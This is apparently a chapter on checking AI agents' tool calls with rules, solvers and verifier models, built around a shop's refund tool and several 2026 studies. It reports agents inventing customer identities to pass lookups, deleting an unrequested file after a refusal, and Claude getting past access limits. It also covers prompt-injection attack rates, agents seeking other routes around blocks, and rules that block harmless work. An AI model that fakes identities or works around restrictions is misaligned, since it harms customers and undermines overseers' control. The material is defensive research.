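Each test covers one case, but a solver can search all the cases that a set of conditions describes. The shop states an *invariant*, a condition every refund must meet, and uses the solver to look for a refund that the rule permits but the invariant forbids.

The hazard analysis supplies a suitable requirement, that refunds on an order must not add up to more than the shop owes. The database doesn't record what the shop owes, so the person who writes the query uses the sum the customer paid. Let *p* be that sum, *r* the total of any earlier refunds, and *a* the amount the agent now proposes. The query leaves out the account, which doesn't affect the sums:

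```
find p, r, a, returned, broken such that
    p > 0  and  0 <= r <= p
    a <= 200
    returned or broken
    r + a > p
```

The first three lines of conditions describe refunds that the rule permits, and the last says that the invariant fails. One possible answer is

*p* = 90, *r* = 0, *a* = 200, with the goods returned.

The rule compares the refund amount with a fixed limit but not with the item's price, so the agent could refund 200 dollars for a 90-dollar lamp.

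The shop adds the condition *a* ≤ *p* and runs the query again. This time the solver finds

*p* = 90, *r* = 90, *a* = 90, with the goods returned.

The customer has already been refunded the full 90 dollars, and the rule permits another 90. The shop replaces the new condition with *r* + *a* ≤ *p*, and the solver reports that no counterexample exists. This result covers every amount and every order that fits the query, while a list of tests could cover only some of them.

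The solver's check covers only the stated invariant, though. The revised rule still permits a refund of minus 5,000 dollars, which the solver doesn't report because a negative refund can't push the total above what the customer paid. The query also assumes that *p* and *r* are accurate.

### ActGov: no release with a counterexample

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, made such queries a condition for releasing new rules. Their system protects agents from instructions that attackers plant in emails and web pages, and its rules, like FORGE's, rely partly on provenance. The system reduces each situation to a fixed list of facts, each with only a few possible values. For example, a parameter can have one of six origins, including the user's request, untrusted content and the model itself. The number of possible situations is therefore finite, so a solver can search them all.

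A language model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, records of harmless tasks and records of observed attacks. The records help identify rules that are too strict, in the case of harmless tasks, or missing, in the case of attacks. A solver then looks for any combination of facts on which the draft breaks a security requirement that the researchers set in advance. If it finds one, the model revises the draft. Administrators review the rules before release, after which they stay fixed.

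The researchers drafted separate rules for two task collections, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks are longer, and some require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. In the main test, GPT-5.5 wrote the rules over ten rounds with human review, and the researchers set aside half of the attack cases for testing. The table shows the results for an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro.

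| Tasks | Rules | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Drafted for AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Drafted for AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Drafted for AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Drafted for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

On familiar tasks, the rules stopped nearly all attacks but moderately reduced the number of harmless tasks agents completed. The reduction varied between models, and an agent on Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks with or without the rules. On unfamiliar tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent could do very little of its work.

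A search for forbidden actions that the rules permit can't detect this second problem, because rules that block everything would pass. The shop should also use the solver to look for a refund that it owes but the rule blocks. Zhou and colleagues' tests of Cedar policies similarly set both a maximum and a minimum for what the rules allow.

The 0.7% shows that rules can pass the solver and still let some attacks through. The solver's result applies to the listed facts, and at run time a language model supplies some of those facts, such as where a parameter came from. Zhang and colleagues also do not list the security requirements they used, so readers can't judge how much the solver rules out when it finds no counterexample.

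### When both specifications are wrong

These checks compare the rules with something else that a person or a model wrote, such as a policy, a list of expected verdicts or an invariant. If both contain the same mistake, the check passes.

The shop's solver query contains such a mistake. Suppose a customer buys two 90-dollar lamps and returns one. The shop owes 90 dollars, but the revised rule permits a refund of 180 because the customer paid 180 and returned goods. The solver reports no counterexample because the invariant has the same fault. The hazard analysis used the word "owes", but the person who wrote the query replaced it with "paid".

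*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) uses simulated office tasks to measure whether messages between agents lead to policy violations, with a program that judges each action. Zhu tested that program against a second one that interpreted the same policy definitions without using the first program's code. The two agreed on all 1,200 reference cases. The checks also rejected all 2,000 records that Zhu had deliberately altered.

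This is good evidence that the software applies the definitions correctly. But as Zhu points out, the programs agreed only about "the same authored specifications", and nobody independently reviewed what those specifications meant. If a definition had left out a necessary approval, both programs would have accepted the same improper payment.

A mathematical proof can show that a program correctly checks a rule as formally stated, but not that the formal statement matches the policy. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a formal statement of each rule in a policy, a program that checks the rule, and a proof that the program detects exactly the violations the statement describes. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them. A person then has to compare only the formal statement with the policy and can skip the program's code.

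That saves a lot of expert work, but the comparison still matters. One of their examples is a retail rule that refunds on cancelled orders must go back to the payment source, which the program checks with `refund_target == payment_source`. A proof can guarantee that the program performs this check correctly for every order, but it can't establish whether the shop wants an exception for expired cards.

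The researchers tested their checkers on simulated customer service for a telephone company, using a small open model. The agent completed 32.2% of tasks without checkers, 83.8% with a version that included proved checkers, and 87.7% with a version whose checkers people had validated by hand. In this test, proof made manual review of the code unnecessary but did not produce better results than validation by hand.

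Examining what the agent did made a much larger difference. With checkers based only on the written policy, the agent completed 42.1% of tasks. After the researchers studied a small number of runs and added rules, it completed 71.1%. They found, for example, that the tasks required the agent to add exactly 2 gigabytes of data to a customer's plan, while the policy said at most 2. A checker proven to enforce "at most 2" would still have accepted 1 gigabyte. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to make checkers catch every violation when some of a policy's rules are implicit.

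### PolicyBank: revising a policy after mistakes

Feedback from someone who knows the right outcome can reveal mistakes that the written policy and the rules share. Choi and colleagues studied how well a system can use such feedback to revise its understanding of a policy. They used the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, where some expected answers contradict the written policy. Benchmark designers would normally correct these contradictions, but the researchers treated the expected answers as the required policy and the written policy as a flawed attempt to state it. They found three kinds of gap.

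| Kind of gap | Written policy | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Insurance pays for cancellations for health or weather reasons | The agent also accepts other reasons, such as a work conflict |
| Missing exception | Customers may exchange an item only for a different version of the product | The agent replaces a broken chair with an identical one |
| False dependency | A customer with a delayed flight may get compensation if they want to change or cancel | The agent offers compensation to eligible customers either way |

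Ten of the original tasks depended on these gaps. For each, the researchers wrote a simpler variant, one with a different customer or product, and a more complicated one. This added 30 tasks, 21 for the airline and nine for the shop.

In PolicyBank, a second model reviews each finished task together with feedback from a trusted developer. It can then add or revise a note about when the agent may use a particular tool, and the agent consults these notes in later tasks. Variants of a task came immediately after the original, so they tested whether the agent could apply a correction to a similar case. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro on the added airline tasks.

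| Information about the gaps | Average success rate | Rate of success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Whether each task passed or failed | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Pass or fail, with an explanation of the right action | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Clarifications of the policy written by people | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Without revision, the model failed almost every task, largely because it followed the written policy. Pass-or-fail feedback helped only a little, since a failure alone doesn't show which clause is wrong. An explanation such as "compensation should have been offered" gives PolicyBank the information it needs to work out which note to change. With explained feedback, the other model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, improved from 0.30 to 0.72 on the same tasks.

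The second column of results shows how often the agent succeeded on all four attempts, which matters if it will face the same situation many times. With explained feedback, Gemini did so less than half the time. PolicyBank changes only the notes the agent reads, so the agent can still misapply them. To enforce a revised note, a shop would have to translate it into a rule for the validation layer and test that rule too.

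One revision corrected a wrongly blocked action but led the agent to allow another that it should have blocked. At first, the agent refused to let an insured customer cancel for a reason other than health or weather. After feedback, the system broadened its note, and the agent then succeeded on the variants. But the broader note also led the agent to permit a voluntary cancellation that the required policy forbids. The system discovered this mistake only because a later task happened to test it. Feedback on the mistake produced a third version of the note, which distinguishes unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

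Even the right answer is uncertain here, because Choi and colleagues describe the intended rule in one place as covering legitimate unforeseen circumstances and in another as covering any reason the customer gives. A customer who has lost interest in the trip qualifies only under the second description.

PolicyBank also provides little evidence about harmful actions that rules let through. The researchers found four gaps, and in all of them the written policy was too strict. Their method made this likely, because they looked for tasks that strong models consistently failed and then for places where a literal reading of the policy prevented the expected action. A policy that was too permissive would not have stood out in the same way.

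The online shop faces a similar imbalance, because customers seldom complain about getting refunds they weren't owed. If the shop revises its rules only after complaints, it will mostly loosen them. It also shouldn't treat a customer's complaint like feedback from a trusted developer, because a fraudster could complain until the shop removed the rule that was blocking the fraud.

After each change, the shop should therefore rerun all its old tests and solver queries, including those for refunds it must block. Suppose the manager responds to the clerk's scenario by letting customers with expired cards name another account. The clerk's test now passes. The old test with a stranger's account also passes, because the card in it is still valid. The shop needs a version of that second test with an expired card. The revised rule fails this test, so the manager can add an identity check before the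 rule takes effect.

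## Measuring what the rules do in operation

After the shop's revised rule has checked real refunds for a few months, the validation layer's log contains 200 blocked calls. The log doesn't show how many of these were bad payments and how many were requests from honest customers, or how many bad payments went through. To find out whether the rule works, the shop has to decide what to count.

### Four measures

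Most of the useful evidence comes from four measures:

- *Precision of blocks* is the share of blocked actions that the required policy forbids.
- *Share of violations caught* is the share of forbidden actions proposed by the agent that the rules block.
- *Task success* is the share of tasks that end with the right result. Benchmarks usually judge this by comparing the final database with the expected one.
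- *Safe completion* is the share of tasks that end with the right result and involve no violation along the way.

Task success and safe completion differ because an agent can get the right result while breaking a rule. If the agent skips an identity check and the caller happens to be the real customer, the right person still gets the right amount and the database looks correct.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 conversations and proposes one refund in each. In 800, everything is in order. In 100, the customer never paid for the order. In the other 100, the shop owes the money, but the agent has not checked who is asking. Only ten refunds are over 500 dollars, all of them on unpaid orders. In the table, the agent gives up when the validation layer blocks a call, and a blocked violation doesn't count against safe completion.

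| Rules | Precision of blocks | Violations caught | Task success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no blocks | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Block refunds over 500 dollars | 100% | 5% | 91% | 81% |
| Block every refund | 20% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Block refunds on unpaid orders | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Block refunds on unpaid orders or without an identity check | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

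The 500-dollar limit has perfect precision but misses 190 of the 200 violations. Under the rule about unpaid orders, the agent completes every task but pays 100 people it has not identified.

The last two rows have the same safe completion, but their failures are very different. Without the identity rule, 100 unidentified callers receive money, while with it 100 customers have to ask again. The shop therefore also needs to know how many violations took effect. If the agent responded to each block by checking the caller's identity and trying again, every figure in the last row would be 100%.

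Precision is the easiest measure to obtain because staff only have to review the blocked calls. To estimate the share of violations caught, they must also look for violations among the refunds that went through, which are far more numerous. If they check a random sample of 300 and find no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%, since at 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the shop pays 9,000 refunds a year, a rate just below 1% still means almost 90 bad payments.

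### Four rules for an airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested fixed rules on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including those the policy forbids. When the agent ran without the rules, 78% of its failures left the database wrong, and no tool reported an error.

The researchers wrote four rules for the tools that change records. The rules block cancellations that the airline's conditions don't allow, baggage changes that misapply the free allowance, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent has not read. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and attempted each of 50 tasks five times. The researchers then repeated the test with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task.

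| Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first test | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Success in the repeat | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Success on the 26 tasks where a rule blocked something, first test | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Success on the other 24 tasks, first test | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, first test | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The gain was almost the same in the repeat, so it was not due to lucky seeds. Most of the gain came from tasks where the rules blocked something, as one would expect if the rules caused it. But the repeat used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the rules would work on new tasks.

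Blocking an action can help an agent succeed. A forbidden cancellation, for example, leaves the database wrong, and blocking it gives the agent a chance to do something else. FORGE's rules also raised average success on airline tasks. In one of the 50 tasks, the customer lies to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Agents with the rules handled all 16 attempts correctly, while agents without them handled at most one of 16. The cancellation rule checks the booking record, which the lie doesn't change.

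Some of the gain may come from the explanation given with each refusal. The researchers did not test whether a generic refusal or a more forceful prompt would have worked equally well.

The success rate of a stronger model, gpt-5.2, rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the rules, which blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 attempts. This test was run only once, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small. The model did worse than before on three tasks in which the rules blocked calls.

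### Auditing each rule

An overall gain can hide a bad rule, so the researchers checked every block made by each of five candidate rules, the four above and one about basic economy tickets. They counted a block as wrong if the benchmark's solution to the task included the blocked change, and as right if it didn't.

| Rule | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision | Change in success without the rule |
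|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only eligible cancellations | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy restrictions | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Fixed number of passengers | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

All 161 of the cancellation rule's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage rule's 42 were. An operator who looked only at the rise from 29.6% to 42.0% might keep both rules.

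The last column is harder to interpret. Removing the cancellation rule from the set of five lowered success by only two points, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that this rule produced nearly all of the 12-point gain. Removing the passenger rule raised success, although all nine of its blocks were correct. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The standard for a right block is also imperfect. If the agent proposes the correct change without first reading the record, the read-first rule rightly blocks the call, but the audit counts the block as wrong because the solution includes that change. This may explain some of the rule's 20 wrong blocks.

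Precision also doesn't measure how many violations got through. The 161 correct blocks give no information about forbidden changes that no rule covered, and the study doesn't count the violations that the rules allowed. Software faults can increase the number of missed violations without lowering precision, because in this system a call went ahead if a rule crashed. A rule that crashed on half of all forbidden cancellations would let that half through and could still have a precision of 100%.

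The researchers ran a comparison on eight retail tasks in which the tools already block many forbidden changes. With the rules added, successes fell from 40 of 64 attempts to 37. The difference could be chance, but the researchers traced most of it to an encoding error. After the agent corrected a faulty request, a rule blocked the corrected version too, although the tool would have accepted it. Where tools already enforce the policy, an extra rule adds little and can block valid requests.

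### Deciding what counts as a violation

Measuring safe completion requires identifying the violations in each conversation. Yu and colleagues did this with hand-written reference rules, separate from the rules they were testing.

On the retail tasks, task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2% with the validation layer, while safe completion (success without a violation) rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Violations occurred in 52 of the agent's 239 successes without the layer and in 11 of 229 with it.

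This gain depends on how one reads the clause requiring the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order. The gain is 6.8 points if every change needs its own "yes", but only 0.7 points if one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. On the airline tasks, safe completion rose substantially under either reading.

A violation rate can also fall because the agent does less. The validation layer that cut violations to 2.6% of the agent's airline changes also cut the number of changes from 353 to 116. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, changes fell from 413 to 28 over 250 conversations, while task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. With only 28 changes, the agent must have changed nothing in at least 89 of the 117 successful conversations.

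Refusing is evidently correct in many of these airline tasks. The Llama agent would probably have succeeded more often with a rule that blocked every change than with no rules. This benchmark therefore likely makes strict rules look better than they would in a shop where most requests are legitimate.

In AgentDojo's simulated office chat, Yu and colleagues' rules cut the success of planted instructions from 70.5% to zero, but also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules block messages to people, channels and web addresses that the user didn't name, and many ordinary tasks require the agent to find these by reading. On travel bookings, the same approach reduced success on ordinary tasks only from 75% to 70%.

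The reference rules can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues checked 228 airline calls that their validation layer would have refused, and the reference rules refused all of them, for an apparent precision of 100%. When the researchers examined a sample of the refusals more closely, they found four that were wrong because both sets of rules had misread the same clause and blocked cabin changes that the policy permits.

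A judge model did not settle the matter. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 calls against the clauses in the reference rules, and the two agreed on only 82, which is no better than chance for this sample. The researchers then compared the 77 disagreements with the airline's and shop's records:

| Cause of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The two interpreted a clause differently | 43 |
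| The reference rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

In four cases, the judge decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but whoever is responsible for the policy needs to resolve the 43 differences of interpretation.

AgentDojo can count an attack as successful even when the rules block it. In the office chat, it recorded successful attacks in 10.5% of the Llama agent's runs with the rules in place. These were eleven runs of the same attack, and the rules blocked every harmful call. The benchmark still counted them as successes because it scored that attack by the calls the agent attempted, whether or not they took effect.

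### High interception but few safe completions

A validation layer can also stop most of the violations it checks for while the agent still completes few tasks safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The agent worked alone in one design, and in the others it also had a planner and a *verifier* that checked each proposed action.

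The verifier was a judge model, not a set of fixed rules. It used the same language model as the agent but with different instructions, which in one version included the airline's or shop's policy. After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the third ran anyway.

The table compares the agent alone with the version whose verifier had the policy.

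| Model and tasks | Success alone | Safe completion alone | Success with verifier | Safe completion with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier without the policy did about as well. It reached the highest safe completion rate in the study, 5.3%, with GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, however, GPT-OSS-20B's verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals the researchers counted as non-compliant.

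The difference arose mainly because agents made up customers' identities. In one retail conversation without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, and the agent called the customer lookup tool with the name John Doe and the postal code 12345. The tool accepted them, the agent completed the task, and the benchmark recorded a success. An audit program found invented or otherwise unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations.

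The verifier was unlikely to stop this, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. Without that instruction, it might block the lookups the agent needs to identify anyone, as one of Yu and colleagues' draft rules did. But the instruction also let the agent identify a customer with made-up details, after which later actions appeared to have the required identity check. The 94.1% therefore probably excludes most of the invented identifiers.

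Sah and colleagues propose a fixed provenance check that rejects any identifier the agent has not retrieved with an earlier tool call. The check would also have to accept details the customer typed, or the agent could never make its first lookup.

The audit may have been too strict, which would make safe completion look rarer than it was. The paper presents one airline conversation, with GPT-OSS-20B and the policy-informed verifier, as a safe success. A customer claims to have booked ten hours ago and demands a refund. The verifier rejects the refund because the booking is older than the customer claims, and the agent explains the policy and transfers the customer to a person. But the table records no safe completions for this model and design. Either the example comes from a run outside the table, or the audit found a violation that the paper's description doesn't mention. The audit may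 have counted the booking number as unsupported because it came from the customer.

Sah and colleagues also attribute the low rates to agents' inability to recover after a rejection, but their figures give this explanation only limited support. Agents succeeded in 18.7% of conversations where the verifier rejected something but no tool reported an error, and in only 21.3% of those with neither problem. The limit of three rejections mattered little, since only 28 conversations reached it.

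Dantas and colleagues attribute this result to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block, though they rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. But safe completion was also close to zero for agents working alone, which had no verifier to get around. One of those agents made the John Doe lookup.

The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation. The designs with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the agent alone.

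### Why the two studies point in different directions

*Reason Less, Verify More* found that checks helped, while *The Verifier Tax* found that they did little. One reason for the difference is that the studies measured different things. The airline study reports only task success, so an agent that got the right result by pretending to be John Doe would have counted as a success. By that measure, Sah and colleagues' verifier made almost no difference.

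The checks also differed in how well they matched the agents' mistakes. The airline agent often tried to cancel ineligible bookings, which a fixed rule could detect from the booking record. The retail agents often invented identities, and the verifier's instructions allowed the calls where they did this. If the airline researchers had written only the baggage rule, their result would probably have looked much worse.

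Yu and colleagues' results suggest that safe completion doesn't have to be low when rules block actions. With fixed rules and a 26-billion-parameter agent, safe completion was just under 48% on both airline and retail tasks. They counted only violations of the clauses in their reference rules, which is probably an easier standard than the one in Sah and colleagues' audit.

The quality of the judge model may also matter. Yu and colleagues compared their airline rules with a judge model that read the whole conversation before each change. Task success was about the same, at 47.6% with the rules and 47.2% with the judge, but conversations took 74% longer with the judge. With a smaller local model as the judge, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts was 16%, half the rate with the rules.

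All the main results come from small or old models. GLM-4-9B and gpt-4o-mini date from 2024 and GPT-OSS-20B from 2025. Today's best agents are far more capable and probably invent fewer identities and recover better from refusals, so neither the 12-point gain nor the 5% ceiling is a good forecast for them. But if a check doesn't cover where a name came from, a lookup for an invented "John Doe" will pass it, whichever model proposes the lookup.

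### When an agent looks for another route

The share of violations caught treats each proposal separately, but an agent can react to a refusal by trying something else. Suppose there are 100 ways to send money to a fraudster and the rules block 98 of them. An agent that picks one way at random and stops if it fails will succeed 2% of the time. If it keeps picking at random without repeating itself, the chance that at least one of its first *n* attempts gets through is

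1 − (100 − *n*)(99 − *n*) / (100 × 99).

| Attempts | Chance that one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 99 | 100% |

The rules are equally complete in every row. An agent that learns from refusals can do better than this, because the reason given may show what to change. For example, if it learns that new accounts need an identity check, it may look for a way to pay through an account already on file.

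The percentage of proposals blocked can overstate how well the rules protect the shop. If the rules block an agent's first 16 attempts at a forbidden payment and the seventeenth succeeds, they have blocked 94.1% of its attempts, but the payment has still gone through. *The Verifier Tax* happens to report the same rate, but its agents were seldom so persistent, and over 95% of their runs of consecutive rejections were only one rejection long. The shop can avoid the problem by also counting the conversations in which any forbidden payment went through.

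Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, gave a more general version of the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an AI system's goal is to make people happy, and its designers find that it plans to give them heroin. They forbid heroin, and the system chooses another drug with almost the same effect. The banned action scored highest against the system's goal, so very similar actions probably score almost as well. The best remaining action is therefore likely to be one of these, with many of the same faults.

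Yudkowsky expects this when the system is searching for actions that achieve a goal, there are too many similar actions for anyone to describe them all, and the designers cannot give the system an exact definition of what they want. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), by contrast, a designer who bans the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. Like the AI system in the argument, businesses often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by adopting a similar one that barely complies.

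When a rule blocks one action, the number of similar actions left open depends heavily on the agent's tools. The `issue_refund` tool has only three parameters, so a solver can check every combination of values relevant to a stated requirement. If the agent can also run any program it writes, nobody can list all the ways it might move money. Yudkowsky therefore recommends confining AI systems to approved kinds of action instead of banning bad ones as they appear.

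The argument originally concerned systems whose designers change the goal by adding penalties. A validation layer instead blocks some ways of achieving the goal without changing it. The argument still applies if the agent keeps trying to finish its task after a refusal, even when it has no harmful goal.

In one of Yu and colleagues' test runs, a user asked an agent to delete file 11. The validation layer refused, and the agent then deleted file 1, which nobody had asked it to delete. The layer allowed this because the user's message contained a numbered list, and the rule treated the list's number 1 as a file the user had named. This case shows that a refusal can lead to a worse action than the one it prevented, though not how often that happens.

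More capable models also work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got past limits on access to data and on one of its own tools. Some involved real websites, including ones run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier that year. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

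The report is good evidence that current models sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to work around. Because it is a collection of cases, it doesn't establish how often they do this or how often they stop instead.

### Agents that stop or ask

A natural reply is that a well-aligned agent won't look for a way around the rules. It will treat a refusal as information about what its user or operator wants, and then stop, ask, or find an acceptable way to do the task. Refusals therefore won't make such an agent more likely to find a small gap in the rules.

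Even the weak agents in *The Verifier Tax* sometimes responded well to a rejection. In one airline task, an agent tried to change a booking before checking the customer's identity. After the verifier rejected the call, the agent apologised, asked for a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, and then completed the change properly. The agent that transferred the customer demanding a refund also responded well.

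Other agents responded less well to refusals. In one airline task from *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent kept getting the same refusals and failed all five attempts. In the eleven office-chat attacks that AgentDojo miscounted, the Llama agent attempted every step of the attack even though the rules blocked each one. The Gemma agent never attempted the full sequence under the same rules, so how an agent responds to a refusal depends partly on the model.

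Yudkowsky accepts that an AI system might be safe if it kept checking new plans with its users and did not deceive them, but he advises against relying on this. A shop can partly test whether its agent behaves this way by recording how often, after a refused call, it asks the customer, hands over to staff, repeats the call, or tries another route to the same result. A new model could change these figures even if the rules stay the same, so the shop should measure them again whenever it switches models.

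The shop can also avoid relying on how the agent reacts to a blocked action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the model cannot try another way out.

However, ending every task at the first refusal would also cut off legitimate tasks. The airline agents did better partly because they could continue after a block, and a customer whose refund needs only an identity check should not have to start again. The shop could let the agent continue when it was refused for missing a step, and end the conversation when the agent tries to pay an account whose number came from a document.
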